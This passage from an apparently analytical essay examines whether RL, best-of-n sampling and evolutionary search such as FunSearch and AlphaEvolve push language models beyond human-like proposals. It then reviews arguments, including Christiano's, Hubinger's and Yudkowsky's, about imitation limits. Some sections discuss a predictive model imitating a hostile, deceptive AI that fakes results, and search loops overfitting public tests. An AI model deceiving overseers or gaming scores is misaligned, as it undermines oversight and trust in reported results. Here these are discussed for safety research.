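Kim and colleagues also have evidence that RL does more than make the base model's correct answers more frequent. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on the RL-trained model's answers raised its accuracy to 74.2%, close to the 74.8% achieved by RL itself. The RL-trained model's answers must have been better to learn from, even though they did not help the base model solve more of the hardest questions. Kim and colleagues think answers of this quality were absent from the base model's output.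 But they count an answer as absent if its probability is below a practical threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the base model may still produce such answers on rare occasions.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to any given problem. Language models don't guess uniformly, but luck could still account for much of a high pass@1024 score on such a test.

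Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) think this explains why base models seem to catch up (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*). They counted a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning were correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher after RL than before at every k they tested, up to 1,024.

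They also give a theoretical reason to expect RL to improve reasoning. Let c be the probability that the model reasons correctly, α the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the same probability after flawed reasoning. For large groups of answers, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average weight of

(1 − c)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does. But the proof assumes that each group contains both right and wrong answers. It therefore doesn't apply to the problems most in dispute, where the model almost never succeeds.

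Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one response with sound reasoning. For the RL-trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, it was five out of six for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and four out of six after RL. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, but they cover very few problems from AIME, where guessing matters most.

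The evidence from programming is also mixed, though it should settle the matter, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there, but Wen and colleagues cite work by Chen and others in which an RL-trained model kept its lead on a newer set of programming problems.

The stricter measure is probably the better one for an overseer. Someone selecting among answers to an unsolved problem has no answer key, so they couldn't tell a lucky guess based on bad reasoning from the wrong answers. A base model's usable coverage may therefore be well below its pass@k.

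### Longer training, and a little help from a teacher

Another objection is that most experiments stop RL too early. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that longer training on a wider range of tasks can expand what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new patterns of reasoning after RL but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall steadily during training, but they trained for only 450 steps and only on mathematics, so their result doesn't rule out a later recovery under broader training.

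Cai and colleagues instead changed which problems the model learns from. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Draw 256 samples per training problem to find which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Train the model on a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the edge of what it can solve.
3. Run ordinary RL on a mixture of problems suited to the model's current level.

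After three rounds with each of five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed on 538 problems in total. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. The net gain of 188 is the fairer figure, because a model that misses a problem in one batch of 256 samples will sometimes solve it in the next by chance.

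The teacher supplied 20 to 43 worked solutions in each round, so the result isn't evidence about RL alone. We can't tell how much these solutions contributed, because the paper compares only the starting model, ordinary RL and the full method.

The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12% of the AIME 2025 problems with 256 samples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen3 base model half that size solved 64% of the same 60 problems. If the test setup kept the models from finishing their answers or presenting them correctly, part of the gain may come from fixing that rather than from better reasoning.

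Still, the method shows that a few dozen outside examples may be enough to produce the first successes, without which RL has nothing to reinforce. A scheme that selects among human-like proposals could similarly train its generator on a few expert demonstrations of the tasks the generator keeps failing.

### Questions that need one search after another

In the tests so far, a model answered each problem in one go. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that RL may have a different effect on agents, which act, see the result and act again. A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" takes two searches, and the agent can't write the second until the first has returned the director's name. Zhai and colleagues therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each attempt.

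The study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first had no further training. The second learned to imitate expert solutions to 200 questions, which were built from a template and the dataset's notes on where to find each answer. The third was trained with RL on the same 200 questions, with a reward for each correct answer. The table shows how many of 100 questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. Where the model could search, it was limited to five searches per attempt.

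| Type of question | No further training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

With one attempt at the chained searches, the model without RL did slightly better than the RL version (36.3% against 33.5%). The RL version moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL gave the agent new capabilities.

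The numbers are too small to support this firmly. The RL version solved five questions that the untrained model did not, and failed on one that the untrained model solved. If RL had made no difference, and each of those six questions was equally likely to favor either model, RL would come out at least this far ahead about 11% of the time. A checkpoint saved after 850 of the same RL run's 1,000 steps solved 78 questions, one more than the untrained model. The mathematics row also gives an idea of the noise, since the imitation version gained five questions there and lost none, although neither kind of training included mathematics.

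Sixty-four failed attempts also don't show that a model can't solve a question. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. The untrained model might therefore have solved the five new questions within a few hundred attempts, although the paper describes them as beyond its reach at any number of attempts.

Zhai and colleagues also conclude that RL shifted probability among strategies the model already had, without adding much to them. The untrained model used an average of 40 different sequences of searches per question across its 64 attempts, and the RL version used 45. Its searches were not unusual for the untrained model, and the larger differences were in how the RL version reasoned about the results. If this conclusion is right, a selector with enough samples should be able to find the same strategies. But the experiment used only one model and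 one temperature setting, so it doesn't show how general the finding is.

The result for imitation is more solid. On chained searches, the RL version solved nine questions that the imitation version missed, while the reverse happened once. A split this uneven in RL's favor would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The imitation version had narrowed to about 15 different search sequences per question. Evidently, an imitator trained on a small set of similar demonstrations can lose much of the variety that selection depends on. A scheme based on human-like proposals would do better with many demonstrators who work in different ways.

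### Getting more from the base model without training

If RL mostly raises the probability of answers the base model already favors, a better sampling method might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling whole answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is 4. An answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

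Sampling from p^α differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each word choice separately. Suppose an answer can start with word A or word B. A leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%. B leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each, or 60% in total. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it starts with B 69% of the time. Sampling from p² weights A by 0.4² and B by 3 × 0.2², so it starts with A 57% of the time. It favors a first word that leads to one very likely answer over one that leads to several less likely answers.

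Nobody can compute p^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It keeps either the new version or the old one at random, with odds that depend mainly on how probable each is under the base model. It repeats this ten times for every block of 192 tokens. The base model's probabilities serve as the selector, so the method needs no answer key or reward model.

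The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The RL version had trained on mathematics.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
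| After RL | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The method came close to RL in mathematics and science and beat it in programming. Unlike RL, it didn't reduce coverage. It outperformed the RL version whenever k was greater than one and matched the base model at high k. But low temperature alone accounts for two-thirds of RL's gain in mathematics. Some of the RL baselines were also poor. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, RL reduced the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so beating that baseline by a wide margin is weak evidence of the method's strength.

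The result has not held up well on newer models or harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to three newer base models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain on MATH500, probably in part because their baseline, sampling at a temperature of 0.6, already captures some of the benefit. On AIME, the method brought no consistent improvement. Its responses there also got stuck repeating text more often, and the share with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. A model's confidence seems useful for selecting answers only when the model is right fairly often.

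The method also needs much more compute than ordinary sampling, because the rewriting makes it generate almost nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a version that builds several answers in parallel and reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

### How few words RL needs to change

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where RL makes a difference. They ran the base model and its RL-trained copy side by side and compared their most likely next tokens at each step. If the tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model as usual. If they differed, they used the RL-trained model's most likely token.

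The mixture took only about 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained model, but it scored 18.4% on the AIME problems with one sample, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% after RL, recovering about 90% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Simple rules for inserting "Wait", another of its habits, reduced accuracy to less than half of the base model's. RL apparently taught the model when to stop and check, which the fixed rules did not reproduce.

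With 256 samples, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the RL-trained model's 61.4%. The base model solved 61.6%, and the mixture's lead over it could still be due to chance. Keeping most of the base model's variety while using a few of the RL-trained model's decisions seems to avoid the loss of coverage that RL otherwise causes.

This is close to selecting one step at a time. If the base model also assigns the borrowed tokens a reasonably high probability, it might have written every step of the answer itself. The complete answers were still quite unlike the base model's, and almost twice as long. A developer could in principle use an RL-trained model to guide a human-like generator without replacing it, but would have to trust the RL-trained model's choices at the points that matter most.

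### When efficiency decides what is usable

Researchers in this dispute distinguish capability expansion, where a model solves problems it could not solve before, from efficiency improvement, where it solves the same problems more reliably. Most of the evidence so far points to efficiency improvement, at least for mathematics and for the smaller models that researchers can afford to test (usually up to 32 billion parameters, as Wen and colleagues note). It is weaker evidence about the much larger RL runs behind today's leading systems.

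But a large enough gain in efficiency can have the same practical effect as a new capability. Suppose RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.001 to 0.5.

| | p = 0.001 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 5,000 samples include a right answer | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| Average samples until the first right answer | 1,000 | 2 |
| Samples needed for a 95% chance of a right answer | about 3,000 | 5 |
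| Time for a person to review the average number of samples, at 10 minutes each | about 4 working weeks | 20 minutes |
| Share of accepted answers that are right, if the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones | 9% | 99% |

The two models have practically the same capability by the measure in the first row. The other rows show that only one of them would be much use to someone without a very accurate checker that takes little effort to run. At p = 0.001, success depends almost entirely on having a good selector. At p = 0.5, a user can often take the first answer, and a simple vote among several will usually be right unless the wrong answers agree too.

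Cheap, reliable tests reduce the difference. If a computer can check a proof or run a program for a fraction of a cent, 3,000 samples may be affordable. Even then, the selector can miss correct answers, as o1-ioi's did.

The gap becomes much wider in long tasks. Suppose a project has ten parts, each as hard as the problem above, and nobody can tell whether it worked until all ten are finished. The model with p = 0.5 completes the whole project about once in 1,000 attempts. The model with p = 0.001 does so about once in 10^30 attempts, which is too many to run. An improvement that only makes the model more efficient on each part therefore gives it a new capability on the whole project. If a selector can check each part before the next one begins, the weaker model can also finish the project, but it needs about 10,000 samples in total, compared with about 20 for the stronger model.

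## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: selection repeated over many generations

Best-of-n draws every sample from the same prompt, so the ten-thousandth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Another method is to show the model its best earlier attempts and ask for something better. The model's weights stay fixed, but each round starts from what earlier rounds selected. Google DeepMind built two systems that work this way, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025, and both beat the best known results on open problems in mathematics.

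### How the loop works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch. A person writes a scoring program and a simple starting program, and marks one function for the language model to improve. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. Pick two stored programs, favoring high scores and short code.
2. Put them in a prompt in order of score, as version 0 and version 1, followed by an empty version 2 for the model to fill in.
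3. Run the new program and score the result. Discard the program if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. Store the program with its score, so that it can appear in later prompts.

FunSearch keeps its programs varied by dividing them into separate groups called islands. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

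Small steps can add up quickly when each one earns a reward. If a record-breaking program is 15 changes away from the starting program, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of making the next useful change in each sample, the loop needs about 1,500 samples.

The loop also avoids having to judge unfinished answers. In FunSearch every candidate is a complete program, so an ordinary scorer can judge it.

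### FunSearch and cap sets

A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three of the points are on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and there are far too many possible sets to check them all.

FunSearch's model wrote only a function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then kept adding the highest-priority point that did not complete a line. The score was the number of points in the final set, so a slightly larger set counted as progress even if it was far below the record. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

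Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of that size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used on the order of a million samples for their results. Their generator was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model fine-tuned on code but not on these problems. They chose a fast model over a better one and found that the exact choice of model made little difference. Showing the model two earlier programs worked better than showing it one, but adding more brought diminishing returns.

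FunSearch's cap set result is probably the best evidence so far that human-like proposals can lead to superhuman results. Its language model, Codey, was trained largely on code written by people and was weak at programming by today's standards. With an exact scorer and enough rounds of selection, Codey's proposals led to a larger cap set than any mathematician had found, with or without a computer.

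People contributed more to a second result, on how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. FunSearch raised the best lower bound on this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. (The best upper bound was 2.756, so the problem remained wide open.)

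### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a larger system on the same plan, using two Gemini 2.0 models.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
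| Effect of a stronger model | No benefit | Better results |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice to 4-by-4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. Apart from special cases such as arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also work recursively on larger matrices.

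The language models produced this method indirectly, by improving a program that then found it. They started with a standard program that searches numerically for multiplication methods and made 15 successive changes to it, such as adding random noise and penalizing entries that were not close to whole or half numbers.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted the value of AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices because it uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method could need as many as 144 real multiplications. Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon addressed this objection by converting the method into one that needs only fractions.

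The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Davis complained that Google had described only the 13 problems with better solutions and had not said how much human effort or how many failed attempts lay behind them.

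### How much the repeated selection adds

Novikov and colleagues tested versions of AlphaEvolve that each had one part missing. The version without evolution always gave the model the same starting program, which makes it close to best-of-n. Another version used only a small language model. Both did clearly worse than the full system at finding matrix multiplication methods, and the version without evolution also did worse on the sphere problem.

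Outside tests are less favorable to evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first drew independent samples and kept the best. The second worked in successive batches and showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

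| Method | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve | Matched or beat AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Successive batches | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | – | 3 of 9 |

The comparison with AlphaEvolve is rough because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, while the other methods used newer Gemini models. On the sphere problem, none of the three got past 438 spheres. But best-of-n came close to AlphaEvolve's results on several other problems, so many of these records probably did not depend on a long chain of improvements.

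How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and also found that a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could decide whether the search succeeded.

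Other methods have therefore beaten several of AlphaEvolve's records. Besides the inequality, ShinkaEvolve slightly improved AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles in a square, and all three methods slightly improved AlphaEvolve's result on spacing points evenly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analyzes 121 runs of four such systems, each lasting 100 rounds. The most common change was adjusting numerical settings. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their settings with a standard optimizer. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final result. Most of the useful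 ideas apparently emerge in the early rounds, and the later rounds mainly tune them.

### The elliptic-curve records of 2026

Recent searches for unusual elliptic curves also relied on selection, but their candidates came from a mathematical construction. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank has a maximum.

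In 2006 Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, found a curve of rank at least 28 by slicing a particular geometric surface. He and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and systems engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, needed only days to beat the old record. By October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

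Anyone can check such a record. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's entry for *curve #302* lists 31 points, and a computer can confirm that they all satisfy the equation and are independent. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 points for the October curve, which a computer can check in the same way.

Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves, of which three are known to have rank at least 32. Finding one curve in about 3 × 10^18 takes about 62 bits of selection, compared with 20 bits for choosing the best of a million samples. All the new curves came from Elkies's 2006 technique, although Li has since found other surfaces that work as well as the original. A large enough search using a human method can therefore beat every record people had set with that method.

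But the method may be approaching its limit. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, told Quanta Magazine that after August he had half expected a new record every week. That didn't happen, and he sees no sign that anyone has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. His colleague Blair Butler thinks finding out whether ranks have a limit would take a new idea.

### Whether the proposals stay human-like

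In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, each change is one the model would plausibly make to the program it is given. As with selecting one step at a time, the final program can still be one the model would almost never write from scratch. If each of 15 changes is the best of 100 candidates, selection can make that exact series of changes up to 100^15, or 10^30, times as likely.

In practice, the programs don't seem to move far from where they start. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically only six changes away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. Most of the other programs did not lead to the best one. On the mathematical problems, the best program was typically about a third longer than the starting program. Runs with a million samples may go further, although nobody seems to have measured this.

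The code also tends to stay readable. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's training on human code. Older evolutionary methods that changed programs at random did not tend to produce readable code. FunSearch also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rules do so only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave a larger space that later items might fill. With 100,000 items, the standard rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rules used 0.03% more. People can easily understand the new rules, though they had not been using them.

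A human-like program can produce results that are not human-like. AlphaEvolve's matrix search was recognizable numerical code, and running it produced a method that mathematicians had missed for 56 years. A person might also write a program that tries millions of actions and takes the one with the highest score. Running it would be ordinary optimization, without the protection that human-like proposals are supposed to give. Such optimization is harmless in mathematics, where the output is only a set of numbers to check. A program that controls money or machines needs limits on what it can do, even if its code looks familiar.

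### What the loop needs from its scorer

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with a fast scorer, a score that shows partial progress, and one separate part of the program to improve. They excluded theorem proving because they saw no good way to score a partly successful proof. (This was a limit of FunSearch and not of AI in general, since AI systems have now proved famous conjectures.)

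The score must also measure what the search is meant to improve. On ten programming problems, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the public scores that guided the search with scores on hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. In one case, the public score rose while the rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

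Designing a good scorer can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. For one practical problem, Google already had a suitable scorer, a simulator that predicts how well a rule assigns jobs to computers in its data centers. AlphaEvolve found a rule, only a few lines long, that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred this rule to a deep RL approach because it performed better and engineers could understand it and predict its behavior.

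When only a person can judge the results, review time limits the loop even more than it limits best-of-n, because each new round has to wait for the ratings. A learned model of the person's judgment would be faster, but repeated selection would also favor proposals that the model mistakenly rates too highly.

Random mistakes are the less serious kind because more test runs can reduce them. Gideoni and colleagues found that automatic searches designing AI systems for mathematics problems used too few test runs, so they chose designs that had scored well by luck. All the chosen designs did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote.

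A consistent bias is worse because it builds up from round to round. Suppose reviewers value an essay's quality but are equally impressed by its length, and the two are unrelated. Choosing the best-rated of 100 essays raises both by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, and people sometimes write essays that long. But if each winner is revised into 100 new essays that vary just as much around it, the essay chosen in the tenth round will be about 18 standard deviations longer than average. No person would write anything like it, even though every round chose among plausible revisions of the previous essay.

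Human judgment can still help if people don't have to score every candidate. In the cap set work, the researchers read a few of the best programs and used what they learned to narrow the search, while the automatic scorer handled the rest.

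## Arguments that human imitation sets a hard limit, and the replies

The experiments so far measured how much selection improved the results of particular generators. Other researchers have tried to work out by argument whether a system that imitates humans must have a capability limit. Some use "imitation" to mean passing for a human, others to mean predicting what humans will write or copying how humans learn, and each meaning puts the limit in a different place.

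### What the human and the AI can both do

Christiano drew the tightest limit, in a proposal to fix a problem with plain imitation. The block-stacking robot described earlier can't stack blocks at human speed, so its closest imitation of the human is to knock the pile over. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano has the human adapt as well, in a game with three players. Hugh, a human, always completes the task but tries to make his work look like the AI's. Arthur, the AI, tries to make its work look like Hugh's. Eva, a second AI, guesses which result is whose. Eva gains a point and Arthur loses one if she guesses correctly, and the reverse happens if she is wrong. In the block example, Hugh would slow down to the robot's 10 seconds, and the robot could then match him by stacking the blocks successfully.

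The limit follows from the rules:

1. Hugh always completes the task, and Eva can learn to tell success from failure.
2. If Arthur keeps failing, Eva can therefore always tell the two apart.
3. So Arthur learns the task only if Hugh and Arthur can each complete it in ways that Eva can't tell apart.

Christiano calls what remains the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, and it can be much weaker than either. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection can't move at all. More precisely, the scheme fails if Eva can learn to sort the ways of completing the task into two groups, one containing nothing Hugh can do and the other nothing Arthur can do.

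The reasoning looks sound, but the limit depends on what counts as the task. Any Go player can put a stone where AlphaGo put move 37, so that move is in the intersection, but beating Lee Sedol is not in it, because Hugh can't do that. A developer who trains an imitator on single moves and uses a stronger selector to choose among them can therefore exceed the limit for whole games.

The limit also depends on how much of the work of Arthur, the AI, is visible to Eva, the evaluator. If Eva sees only a finished document and none of the drafts, Arthur can write it by methods that no person would use, as long as the result looks human. Showing the evaluator less raises the ceiling but gives less assurance that the AI works as a human would.

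### Bootstrapping past the human

Christiano proposes bootstrapping as a way past the limit, and on Arbital he uses chess as an example. A chess expert would want assistants that evaluate moves and point out the main considerations in a position. The expert demonstrates both jobs, as well as which move to play, and new assistants learn from the demonstrations. The expert can work with the latest assistants throughout, so the process needs no separate rounds.

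Suppose the first assistants learn to rate chess positions as the expert would at a glance. To rate a position more carefully, the expert asks them to rate each of the 30 positions one move ahead and takes the rating of the best one for the side to move. The second assistants learn to give that more careful rating immediately, in effect looking one move ahead. After ten such rounds, the ratings take account of 30^10 lines of play, or about 600 trillion, although the expert never consulted more than 30 assistants about a position. This assumes that every assistant copies the expert's ratings without error.

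An expert who follows a fixed rule like this adds nothing that a computer couldn't. Christiano himself wrote that in some domains bootstrapping reduces to standard RL, such as Q-learning, which estimates a move's value from the values of the positions it leads to. The only difference would be "a gratuitous human in the loop", who makes the training data far more expensive. AlphaGo Zero later did something very similar without a human and far surpassed every human player. Bootstrapping can therefore raise the ceiling, but it is unclear how human-like the resulting system would remain.

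With plain imitation, an overseer can say that a human might have done what the AI did. After ten rounds of bootstrapping, the overseer can say only that a human might have done it with advice from assistants nine rounds removed from an unaided human. If each round has a 5% chance of introducing a flaw that the human misses but would have rejected, ten rounds have about a 40% chance of introducing at least one. Christiano was also less certain that bootstrapping would work when the human has to adapt to the AI, as Hugh does, than he was about his related proposals.

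### What no conceivable human could produce

A much higher limit comes from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of the text it would find in the world, and a prompt as evidence about which text that is. A prompt that looks like the start of a paper by a leading researcher gets a prediction of what that researcher would write. Their argument for a limit has three premises:

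1. The model's output is its prediction of what would follow the prompt.
2. If the prompt asks for something beyond any human's ability, the likeliest author is an AI.
3. That AI may have harmful goals, in which case the model will write what a harmful AI would write.

They conclude that this method cannot safely produce anything that no conceivable human society could produce. The model may well be able to write such a thing, but only by imitating an AI, which defeats the purpose of restricting it to imitating humans.

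A prompt can lead the model to imitate a hostile AI even when it describes something humans could achieve. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 probability to a hostile superintelligent AI already existing and being willing to fake whatever the prompt describes. If humans would manage the described achievement with probability 1 in 100, the author is human with about 99% probability, but if they would manage it with probability one in a million, the author is the AI with about 99% probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise developers to try increasingly demanding prompts and stop when the results stop improving. Asking for more than the model can do makes an AI author more likely without improving the results.

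This still allows for capabilities well beyond any real person's. A prompt can describe authors who never existed, such as a group of highly capable people who worked on a problem for five years under perfect conditions. Hubinger and colleagues call this level "max human". They hope the first models able to transform society will still be below it, and that people can use those models to help make later ones safe.

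It is less clear whether a model could predict such a group's work, since its training data contains few texts of that quality and none by that group. The Go imitators described earlier fell short of the top players they copied, probably because they did not look ahead. Letting the model reason in writing should help, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be necessary, but each written step must then also be a prediction of what a human reasoner would write. "Max human" is therefore an upper limit on what this method can safely produce, and real models may stop far below it.

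Drawing more samples also raises the risk that one comes from a predicted deceptive AI. If each sample independently has probability p of doing so, the first should appear after about 1/p draws. With p at 1 in 100,000, a million samples would contain about ten, and a selector that picks the most impressive answer may well choose one of them.

Hubinger and colleagues are also pessimistic about bootstrapping for this kind of model, though they think some versions might work. Training on assisted answers makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, because an AI helped write those answers. Feeding answers back into new prompts has a similar effect. A prompt might then contain a year's worth of new research that appeared overnight, which humans are unlikely to have produced.

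### When predicting text is harder than writing it

A common argument for a much lower limit is that language models learn from human text, so they can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that this is wrong about GPTs, the language models that OpenAI trains to predict the next token. The best-known rebuttal is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI.

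Yudkowsky's main point is that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 101 and 103, multiplies them, and writes "10,403, 101, 103". A model that processes the text from left to right has to factor 10,403 to predict what comes next. A computer can instantly multiply two primes of several hundred digits, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover them from the product.

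Much ordinary text has the same structure. A scientist reports the result of an experiment after running it, while the model has to predict the result from the description of the method. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) argues this with the example of a doctor, who can copy a blood test result into a patient's file, while a model has to infer it from the symptoms. Predicting a person's mistakes can also take more knowledge than making them. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the model has reached human ability.

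A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that a system's training objective is very weak evidence of what it can do, since plenty of people try to predict lottery numbers and still can't. A model with limited computing power will use it where it most improves predictions, and factoring huge numbers or guessing someone's random slips would be a poor use of it. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that training on human text can't produce more than human ability. The commenter agreed that the claim is false but still thought the post's comparison between the model's task and "being an actual human" was confused.

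Even a perfect predictor would mostly write like a human. Training minimizes the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gives to the text x that actually comes next. If p is the true distribution of human text, this average is

H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself. The KL divergence in the second term is zero only if q equals p. A perfectly trained model, sampled at temperature 1, therefore writes what people write in the same context, with the same mistakes. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes that person's errors. She may be much smarter than her character, but the audience won't see it. Selection or a low temperature can improve on the samples, but a harder training task doesn't do so by itself.

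The exception is text whose next words depend on something other than a person's judgment. Given a 600-digit product in the format of that web page, a perfect predictor would write the factors, which no person could work out from the product. Cunningham's idea of asking a model to complete an astronomical record relies on the same effect. But this helps little when the task is to propose a plan, because it is hard to think of a document that lists problems followed by plans better than any human could devise.

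RL can also bring out ability that ordinary samples don't show. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* considered the question academic by 2024, because developers no longer train models only to predict human text. The question still matters for anyone who wants to rely on human-like proposals, who would have to do without much of the RL.

### Learning that changes the learner

The most developed recent argument for a hard limit concerns continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. His argument is roughly this:

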